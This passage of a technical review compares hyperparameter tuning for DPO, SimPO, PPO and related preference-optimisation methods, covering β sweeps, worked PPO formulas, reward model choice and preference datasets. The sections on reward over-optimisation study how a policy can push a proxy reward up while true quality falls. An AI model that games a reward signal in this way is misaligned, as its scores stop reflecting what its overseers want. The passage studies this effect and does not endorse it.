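The adapter rank sets the size of the small matrices that this project trained instead of the full model. The whole spread is 3.6 points, and the standard deviation between three seeds of a later version was 0.6, so the differences are probably real. A β of 0.01 was the worst choice here.

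*PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a variant of DPO that corrects doubtful preference labels. Its sweep holds the learning rate and β fixed and varies six settings of the new method, with four values each. All 24 configurations beat plain DPO, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%, a spread of roughly 83 Elo points. The default configuration won 58.3%, about 45 Elo points below the best, although the best of 24 noisy results will look better than it is.

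The difference in task explains part of the contrast with Mahadik and colleagues' 295 points. The model in the paraphrase study answers with a label, which can only be right or wrong, and after nine passes of supervised training it is already mostly right. A chat model's answers can get longer, vaguer or more repetitive, and a judge can penalise any of these changes.

Measured sensitivity also depends on the metric. Accuracy changes only when the model's choice flips, whereas any visible change in an answer can affect an Elo rating. Noise can hide sensitivity too. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) varies the learning rate and the length of training over twelve configurations of a 1-billion-parameter model, using 224 test prompts. One win rate of 52.2% has a 95% interval from 45.8% to 58.7%, which is 90 Elo points wide, more than the entire spread in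 *PLC-DPO*.

The legal sweep covers a twentyfold range of β, wider than Mahadik and colleagues' eightfold range at 4 billion parameters. But it changes one setting at a time from a good default, so it never combines, for example, a high learning rate with a low β. With such combinations, the model can change fastest and nearly every preference pair keeps contributing to the gradient. A full grid includes them, so its results vary more. One-at-a-time sweeps are therefore a poor guide to the worst case, though not necessarily to how much can still be gained near the default.

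Models also respond differently to β, and nobody has established why. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) applies the same sweep of β to three models with about 7 billion parameters. Mistral's abilities changed abruptly at certain values, Llama 2's changed selectively, and Qwen 1.5's changed smoothly. Training at a high β also caused losses of ability that remained after β was lowered. A search that lowers β partway through a run may therefore get a different result from one that starts with a low β.

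### Newer losses with equal tuning

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss and usually report an improvement over DPO. Part of that improvement may come from a poorly tuned DPO baseline. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, is one of the best-known alternatives. It drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and trains the model so that the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by a margin γ.

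Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses with broadly similar searches, trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each. The experiments took 651 GPU-days. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B went from 2.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 19.0% with DPO. Three other losses that compare the two answers in a pair scored 19.1% (IPO), 20.9% (ORPO) and 21.5% (SimPO), with 95% intervals of about two points either way. When the scores are converted to Elo, SimPO leads DPO by roughly 27 points, while DPO leads the supervised model by 380.

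The other four losses, which raise the preferred answer and lower the rejected one independently of the gap between them, scored 13.5% to 17.3%. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses won 90% to 93% of comparisons, and DPO was in the middle.

The search was not perfectly equal. At 8 billion parameters, SimPO was tested with only one learning rate and still came first on Arena-Hard. DPO's best learning rate was the highest tested, so DPO might have done better with a wider range. Neither flaw favours DPO, and it remains plausible that SimPO has a modest lead on this benchmark.

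Tuning made a larger difference than most choices of loss. ORPO and a related loss called ASFT originally had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on the summaries rose by 43.4 percentage points and ORPO's by 7.0.

Im and colleagues' comparison is less even. Their loss, N-DPO, adds a penalty to DPO that keeps the combined probability of the two answers close to its original value, which counters the fall described above. It also averages log-probabilities over length. If they ran every combination of the values they list, they tried 45 configurations of N-DPO per model and 9 of DPO. DPO's best β was always the lowest value they tried.

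| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 23.7 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0 | 9.9 | 5.2 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The abstract gives N-DPO's relative gain on Llama as over 20%, but the scores give 15%. If configuration scores were normally distributed and the losses were equally good, the best of 45 configurations would still be expected to score about 0.7 standard deviations above the best of 9. But Im and colleagues chose their settings on the older AlpacaEval 1, where DPO scored slightly higher than N-DPO on two of the three models, so the extra configurations don't obviously explain N-DPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2. N-DPO may be a little better, and a wider search over β for DPO could remove some of the difference.

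In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using default settings instead of tuning each method. Each method was run with five seeds and tested on grade-school mathematics. DPO averaged 49.8%. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

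That doesn't show that the losses are equal, because DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, and five seeds would usually miss a true gain of one or two points. Even ORPO's lead of 4.1 points wasn't statistically significant. SimPO's result also depends on its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, so a pair reaches the margin only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected one's. Its geometric mean probability per token would have to be nearly 150 times as high, which almost no pair would achieve. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best β for SimPO was between 0.5 and 2. Yet with Li's settings and a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO was the best of the five methods compared, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, so the settings can't be the whole explanation.

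These experiments are consistent with SimPO or ORPO having a real but small advantage over well-tuned DPO on some models. They give little support to the larger gains that tend to appear in comparisons with a default DPO run.

### Losses that adjust β or make it matter less

Ease of tuning could also be a reason to use a particular loss. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) criticises comparing only the best version of each method after a grid search, which is impractical for many practitioners. It instead compares how robust the methods are to different hyperparameter settings, and finds a length-normalised DPO more stable than the original.

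The gradient suggests that this is because ordinary DPO sums h over all the tokens, so the weight on pairs of long answers tends to fade sooner than the weight on pairs of short ones, and no single β suits both. Averaging over tokens, as N-DPO does, removes this length dependence and changes the scale of β, which is why Im and colleagues' best values were between 1 and 3 for N-DPO but between 0.01 and 0.03 for DPO.

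Other methods change β during training. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two of them. β-DPO adjusts β according to the quality of the preference pairs and filters out pairs that look like outliers. ε-DPO checks how the model's preference on each pair would change if β were slightly lower or slightly higher, then adjusts β for that pair within a small range. Each method adds a setting, which is the strength of the filter in β-DPO and the width of the range in ε-DPO.

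The results for β-DPO are mixed. In Li's experiment it averaged 45.8%, four points below DPO, and its standard deviation between seeds was 4.3 points, nearly twice DPO's. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, it won 57.6% of comparisons with DPO. With 224 prompts, sampling error alone is about ±6.5 points, so the result is only just distinguishable from a tie.

A method that made β irrelevant would still leave the learning rate to tune, and at 4 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate once was enough to go from the best core configuration to nearly the worst. Removing β could still usefully reduce the number of trials needed. If the learning rate and β behave as two effective hyperparameters near the optimum, and removing β leaves one, halving the expected gap to the best score would take 1.4 times as many random trials instead of twice as many. Measuring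 the actual reduction would require curves of the expected best score, like those Dodge and colleagues recommend, for both DPO and an adaptive method. A comparison at one setting per method, like Li's, can't provide these curves.

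## PPO settings and the choice of reward model

PPO has several times as many settings as DPO. Each one acts at a particular point in the training cycle, so following a single batch is the easiest way to see what they do.

### One PPO update

The model in training first answers each prompt in the batch. The settings for this step are the batch size, the maximum length, the number of answers per prompt and the sampling temperature, which sets how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. Ivison and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7, while *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

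The reward model then gives each answer a single score, r. Ivison and colleagues replace this score with −10 if the answer hits the length limit before it is complete.

Next, the training program turns that single score into a reward for every token. Token t gets

r_t = −β · [log π(y_t) − log π₀(y_t)], plus r if it is the last token

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. β and the choice of reference model act here. The charges add up over the answer. An answer that has become e^20 times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 1 point of reward when β is 0.05 and 2 points when β is 0.1.

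The program then estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much better the answer turned out than the value model had expected. If V_t is the value model's estimate, just before token t, of the reward still to come, then

δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …

The discount γ is 1 in both projects. The setting λ determines how much credit a token gets for what happens later. Ivison and colleagues use 0.95, and Xu and colleagues use 1. Here is an invented answer of three tokens, with a score of 2.0, a β of 0.05 and a λ of 0.95:

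| Token | log π − log π₀ | r_t | V_t | δ_t | A_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.010 | 1.5 | 0.090 | 0.447 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 1.6 | 0.205 | 0.376 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.980 | 1.8 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

All three advantages are positive, so training would make all three tokens more likely. But many implementations first normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. These tokens would then become less likely if their advantages were below the batch average.

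Finally, the program updates the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The loss, averaged over tokens, is

loss = −min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. So ε limits movement since the batch was written, while β limits movement away from the reference model. The learning rate also acts here.

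Some of these settings have no effect in some set-ups. Ivison and colleagues make only one update per batch by default, so ρ is exactly 1 when the program calculates the gradient, and ε does nothing. Searching over ε with this default would waste trials. Xu and colleagues split 512 answers into four parts and update after each, so ε can matter.

The value model also makes PPO sensitive to the overall level of the reward scores, which preference data can't determine. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference, but Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that it can change PPO's updates. In the example, the value model would still expect a total of about 1.5, so the advantages would jump to 9.5, 9.9 and 10.2. PPO would treat every token as much better than expected until the value model adjusted to the new scores.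 Ivison and colleagues start the value model as a copy of the reward model, so it begins on roughly the right scale, which may be why differences in score range caused them little trouble. Wu and colleagues' method, P3O, samples two answers per prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so any constant added to both cancels and there is no value model to tune.

### Sweeps of β and the learning rate

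In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues swept the coefficient β for InstructGPT and got the best results from 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2. Trying successive powers of ten would have been enough to find the good region.

Xu and colleagues tried four values of β on a dialogue task, starting from a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint and scoring the results with a reward model that they had not used in training. The SFT checkpoint scored 0.532. PPO scored 0.705 with β at 0, 0.720 at 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 lost nearly half of PPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint, while halving it to 0.05 made almost no difference. Over the three values above zero, DPO's scores varied only from 0.597 to 0.611, and PPO's spread was about six times as large. But most people would have tried 0.05 or 0.1, and a finer search between those two values would probably improve the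 score very little.

A β of 0 did fairly well in this experiment but badly for InstructGPT. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, since stopping a run before it goes wrong can partly substitute for the penalty.

On programming problems, the same sweep with a 13-billion-parameter model gave success rates of 13.0%, 14.1%, 15.1% and 14.9%. Here the largest β did nearly as well as the best one, and training without a penalty lowered the success rate by about two points.

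There is less published evidence about the learning rate. Wu and colleagues ran PPO at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10⁻⁶ and kept the rate that best balanced reward against divergence from the SFT checkpoint. They then used that rate for P3O and an online version of DPO without further tuning, which if anything favoured PPO. They didn't report a score for each rate, so the sweep doesn't show how much the choice mattered. Ivison and colleagues also settled on 1 × 10⁻⁶, while Xu and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a larger batch. This tenfold difference between working recipes is a reason not to copy a learning rate without the other settings.

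Wu and colleagues also varied β from 0.02 to 0.2 for P3O. Higher values slightly improved the reward at a given divergence but lowered the final reward by more, so they favoured a smaller β. But they measured reward with the same reward model they trained against, and a smaller β makes that score easier to raise because it restrains the policy less. The problem shows in their comparison of methods, where online DPO tied with P3O at 49.5% when the reward model picked the winners but won only 45.4% of comparisons when GPT-4 did. Online DPO had also moved further from the SFT checkpoint, with a divergence of 12.0 against 9.8 for P3O.

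The effect of clipping also depends on the learning rate. Wu and colleagues ran P3O with and without clipping at learning rates of 1, 5 and 10 × 10⁻⁶. Clipping helped more at the higher rates, because at a low rate the probability ratios stay close to 1 even without it.

### Normalisation, batch size and a moving reference

Xu and colleagues also tested three implementation choices: advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the model being trained. With a moving reference, the KL penalty penalises the model's recent movement instead of its total movement. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above.

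| Version | Dialogue reward | Introductory APPS problems solved in 5 attempts | CodeContests problems solved in 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT checkpoint | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| Larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

APPS and CodeContests are sets of programming problems, and the reward came from test cases. Basic PPO left the model worse than its SFT checkpoint on both. Normalisation made the largest difference, adding 20.1 percentage points on APPS and 7.7 on CodeContests. Xu and colleagues say the larger batch had the most important benefit. On APPS, this is true only in the sense that normalisation reversed the loss from basic PPO and the larger batch then raised PPO above the SFT checkpoint.

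On dialogue, all three changes together added 0.012 to a gain that was already 0.174. The same choices that determine whether PPO works at all on code made very little difference in ordinary preference tuning. These figures could depend on the order in which the changes were added, since a moving reference might help more or less without the larger batch.

"Batch size" can also mean either the number of prompts the model answers at a time or the number used in each update. Ivison and colleagues raised the first from 64 to 512 and kept the second at 64. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average score over their benchmarks from 61.7 to 61.1. The later updates on each batch used answers from a slightly outdated model, which severely destabilised training until they recalculated probabilities and value estimates before every update. Generating four answers per prompt,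 in batches of 256 prompts, recovered half of the drop in score but took 32 hours.

The faster version could be useful for a search, because five trial runs would take about as long as one at full quality. This assumes that configurations rank in roughly the same order in both versions, which Ivison and colleagues did not test.

The best length of training also differs between studies. Ivison and colleagues found no benefit from more than one pass over the prompts, and some longer runs collapsed. Xu and colleagues trained for five passes on dialogue and sixteen on code, then picked the best checkpoint.

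### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation (high scores for bad answers) in an artificial setting. They replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, trained smaller reward models on the rest, and ran PPO against the smaller models.

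Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The true reward, measured from the starting level, followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve is unreliable very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Elsewhere it rises, peaks and then falls. Setting its slope, a − b · ln d − b, to zero gives the peak:

d* = e^(a/b − 1), with R(d*) = b · d*

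For any other distance, written as k times d*, the share of the maximum gain is

R(k · d*) / R(d*) = k(1 − ln k)

The table doesn't depend on the constants, so it applies to every reward model that follows the curve. Since d is a square root, k is the square root of the ratio in the left-hand column.

| KL divergence relative to the best | Share of the maximum gain |
| --- | --- |
| One tenth | 68% |
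| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| Ten times | −48% |

Tuning to within a factor of two of the best divergence leaves at most 8% of the gain unrealised, while overshooting it tenfold makes the model worse than the SFT checkpoint. A wide sweep of β can therefore produce an enormous spread in results even though a sensible choice leaves little to gain. Overshooting also does more harm than undershooting by the same factor, which favours a cautious setting when the peak is uncertain.

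In these experiments, a stayed about the same across reward model sizes, while b fell as the models grew. A small fall in b greatly increases the best divergence. With invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.25 for b, the best divergence is 16 and the gain is 1.01. Reducing b to 0.20 raises these to 55 and 1.48. A larger reward model can therefore support much more optimisation, and so a lower β.

The size of the language model made less difference. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, though the larger model gained less from training. Reward models hardly improved on guessing until they were trained on about 2,000 preference comparisons.

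Gao and colleagues set the penalty weight β to zero in most runs and varied it in one experiment. For a given divergence, the penalty did not improve the true reward, and only stopped the model from diverging further, much as ending the run early would. If so, β and training length are partly interchangeable, and searching over both may be almost like searching over one. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that this result was sensitive to other hyperparameters, so it may not hold under other settings.

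*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve to DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true reward, and finds that the same formula fits. So leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The exact shares in the table therefore depend on the choice of formula, and the DPO data aren't enough to decide between the two.

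Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model of the problem, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The formula takes the smaller of two limits, so allowing more divergence stops helping once K reaches about the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the useful divergence by 2.3 and the bound on the gain by 10%.

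Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But they selected or reweighted the initial model's answers instead of running PPO, which needs far more divergence from the initial model for the same improvement. The square-root-of-a-logarithm shape may carry over to PPO, but the best value of K almost certainly won't.

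### Larger and more accurate reward models

Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on two sets of preferences, and used each one to tune the same 13-billion-parameter model with PPO. The smaller set was UltraFeedback, with 60,908 pairs, and the larger was a mixture of 259,851 pairs from six sources. They also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In a second direct test, best-of-16, the SFT checkpoint writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

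| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward models' RewardBench scores span 18.8 points, but the final averages span only 1.2. The SFT checkpoint averaged 56.8, so even the worst of these reward models gave 80% of the best one's gain. Scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, varied much more and account for most of the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model's lead. The SFT checkpoint scored 46.0 on that test. The order of the averages is somewhat uncertain, because Ivison and colleagues report 61.7 in another comparison for what they describe as the same set-up that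 scored 62.2 in the first row.

A search that used RewardBench to choose a reward model with little compute would have picked the one with the lowest final average. The best-of-16 test would have picked the one with the highest, though with only four candidates this could be luck.

The best β also depended on the size of the reward model. Ivison and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05 in their pilot experiments. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β fell. Performance was more robust with the 70-billion-parameter model, and at 0.0325 it was higher than with the smaller one. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' curve, which peaks further out for a larger reward model. A large reward model may therefore reduce the amount of tuning needed even when it hardly improves the best score.

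Which β looks best also depends on the benchmark. At the lowest β, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest, but the GSM8K score fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so fitting the reward model more closely almost automatically improves that score. Longer training had a similar effect. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving over three passes through the data, but GSM8K scores peaked after one pass and scores on a test of following precise instructions peaked after half a pass. A search that maximised AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen too low a β and too long a run.

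The prompts for PPO matter mainly when they match the goal. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, GSM8K accuracy reached 62%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set did not improve the overall average. With the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, adding them lowered the original language model's average by 0.4 points. When Ivison and colleagues used the same hyperparameters on a newer model based on Llama 3, the average fell by 6.9 points.

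### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A reward model's accuracy is how often it ranks two answers correctly, regardless of how far apart it scores them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that this distance matters for training. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores across the language model's own answers to a prompt. If these scores are nearly equal, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

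They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so they also ran experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, again treating a strong reward model's scores as the true reward.

Razin and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the language model's own answers with one trained only on other models' answers. The first had twice the reward variance, 0.63 against 0.31. It was also more accurate on the language model's own answers (66% against 59%) but less accurate on other models' answers (63% against 76%), so a benchmark of other models' answers would have scored the wrong one higher. They also built a reward model with perfect rankings by moving the true scores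 closer together, which reduced the variance to 0.11. Training against it was much slower than training against the less accurate models.

After one pass, the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because of the artificial model with perfect rankings, and all three correlations are based on only a handful of reward models.

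The reward model's accuracy matters more in longer runs. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward, but with enough training, the true reward achieved with such models levels off sooner and can fall. A search that ends weak runs early could therefore keep a reward model that produces fast early gains and discard one that would have led to a higher final true reward.

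The best reward model also depends on the language model, as Razin and colleagues found when they used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several small Pythia and Llama models. The reward model with the highest reward variance was too inaccurate to give the best true reward, and the most accurate one was not always best either.

A reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the results of tuning with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had come to correlate with worse results after tuning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a harder benchmark and compares its scores with PPO results. Six reward models built from the same family as the language model, using similar prompts, scored from 59.9 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but their PPO averages all fell between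 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models from a different family, or with unfamiliar prompts, could do well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several answers, but did worse in PPO.

These results suggest that a team that already builds its reward model from its own language model could gain perhaps a point of average score by choosing a better reward model. A team that downloads whichever reward model tops a leaderboard may gain more, and a short trial run on its own language model would be a better test than the leaderboard.

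### Online methods without a value model

Razin and colleagues trained with RLOO, which needs far fewer computing resources than PPO because it has no value model. It samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is similar, but it subtracts the average reward of the whole group and, in its original form, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Both methods remove λ and the value model's settings, but add a setting for the number of answers per prompt.

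Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect in either method, as in P3O. In GRPO, multiplying the rewards by a constant has no effect either, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. A given β therefore restrains training equally at any reward scale, whereas in PPO a change of scale can require a new β. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions about reward variance also hold for GRPO.

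Razin and colleagues still include the KL penalty in their objective, but DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025 for training on mathematics, leaves it out. In that setting a program checks the answers, so there is no learned reward model to over-optimise, and a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. Preference tuning still relies on a learned reward model, so it needs some restraint from β, early stopping or both. None of the numerical sweeps above used GRPO, so their best values of β shouldn't be carried over to it.

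### PPO against DPO

With the same preference data, PPO had a higher average score than DPO in all five of Ivison and colleagues' comparisons. Its lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points across datasets and averaged 0.7, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. By skill, PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Without coding, its average lead across the other five categories would be 0.2 points.

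Xu and colleagues found a larger gap on dialogue, where PPO's reward was 0.718 and DPO's was 0.611. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, PPO won 42, lost 30 and tied 28. Counting each tie as half a win, PPO's win rate was 56% (about 42 Elo points), with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The tuning was also uneven, because the main DPO runs used a fixed β and learning rate and varied only the batch size, though a separate sweep of β didn't find a much better value.

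PPO has a structural advantage over DPO. If the preference pairs compare only answers A and B, with A preferred, the DPO loss reaches its minimum once the model stops writing B. The model could then write A 10% of the time and an answer C, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. PPO would sample C, score it and penalise the change in its probability. Xu and colleagues proved that the solutions PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

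DPO can get some of the same benefit from newly generated answers. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly generated new answers, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again, the reward rose to 0.678, closing over 60% of the gap. On hard programming problems, however, even this version of DPO did worse than the SFT checkpoint, while PPO did better than the checkpoint.

PPO's lead also has to be weighed against its training time. Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs took about eight times as long as their DPO runs, not counting reward model training. If DPO scores under different reasonable settings are normally distributed, the best of eight runs should be 1.42 standard deviations above the average. If the true standard deviation between configurations were half a point, a search of eight DPO runs would gain 0.7 points over a typical setting, as much as PPO's average lead.

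## Preference data and safety outcomes

PPO outperformed DPO by an average of 0.7 points when both were trained on the same preference data. Changing the preference data can move the average score by almost ten points. More than half of that difference comes from safety, which is easy to miss when scores are averaged over many skills.

### What makes preference data good or bad

A model can learn from a preference dataset only what its pairs cover. HH-RLHF is a large set of human judgements on both helpfulness and harmlessness. When Xu and colleagues trained on a helpfulness-only subset, PPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint fell from 0.186 to 0.070 on their reward scale, and DPO's fell from 0.083 to 0.012.

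Who judges the answers, and by what standard, also matters. Volunteers on a public website, paid annotators and GPT-4 judge answers differently, and asking which answer is better is different from asking which is less harmful.

Some labels are mistakes. Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but carelessness flips a fifth of the labels at random. The labels then favor A 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap shrinks from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. Roughly halving the reward gap has about the same effect as doubling β, because only the ratio of the gap to β matters. A lower β can therefore partly compensate for random noise, given enough pairs to average over. Changing β can't correct a systematic error, such as annotators consistently preferring the more obliging answer to a dangerous question.

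The answers in preference data can be more or less like the model's own. If the model would never write either answer in a pair, training on that pair with DPO may do little to change what it does write.

### Fourteen datasets under one configuration

Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. Each run started from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.01 and three passes over the data. The average covers six categories, three of which appear here.

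| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Safety | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
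| HelpSteer | human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 46.1 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 43.4 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
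| *SFT checkpoint* | | | 56.6 | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

With this configuration, the median public dataset gave an average score of 57.2, only 0.4 points above the SFT checkpoint, and only three datasets raised the average by more than two points. Factuality hardly changed with any dataset.

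The number of preference pairs in a dataset is a poor guide to its results. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the data. The rule for choosing the preferred answer in each pair made some difference. Both UltraFeedback rows use the same collection of answers, but ranking the answers by the average of scores for separate qualities did 0.7 points better than ranking them by a single overall score.

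Ivison and colleagues also tested how good the answers have to be. They made three subsets of UltraFeedback with 10,000 prompts each, one with answers from strong models such as GPT-4, one from middling models and one from weak models. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so with GPT-4 as the judge, the strength of the models that generated the answers hardly mattered. Subsets built from different prompt sources averaged between 56.7 and 58.9, but the lowest-scoring subset had only 811 prompts and the highest-scoring about 21,000, so size may explain part of the difference.

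The learning rate and β came from pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and were reused for every other dataset. Three passes over 500,000 pairs is also about 72 times as much training as three passes over PRM800k. Since the best settings can change with the dataset, retuning for each one might narrow some of these gaps.

### Why the ranking of choices depends on the options

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important choice, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for PPO. That order holds for the distance from the worst option to the best. It doesn't hold for the distance from a sensible alternative to the best:

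| Choice | Options compared | Best minus worst | Best minus a sensible alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference data | 14 datasets, with DPO | 9.5 | 0.7 (UltraFeedback, overall score) |
| Algorithm | PPO or DPO, on UltraFeedback | 1.2 | 1.2 (DPO) |
| Reward model | four models | 1.2 | 0.6 (the smaller UltraFeedback model) |
| PPO prompts | general, or with added mathematics and code | 0.4 | 0.4 (the mixed prompts) |

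A team already planning to use UltraFeedback gains more from switching to PPO than from choosing the better set of labels. If the alternative were Nectar, the choice of data would again make the largest difference, at 1.8 points. Leaving out the two Chatbot Arena datasets cuts the range across datasets from 9.5 to 4.8 points.

The order of the other choices is also unstable. Mixed prompts lowered the Llama 3 model's score by 6.9 points, which would put prompts second. The ranking omits the learning rate and β because the comparison held them fixed, but a bad enough learning rate can easily do as much damage as a bad dataset.

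The practical advice for most teams is still to look at the data first. It is easy to choose a bad dataset by mistake, and a team that cared mainly about chat quality would have found no warning sign in the Chatbot Arena data.

### Safety scores hidden in the average

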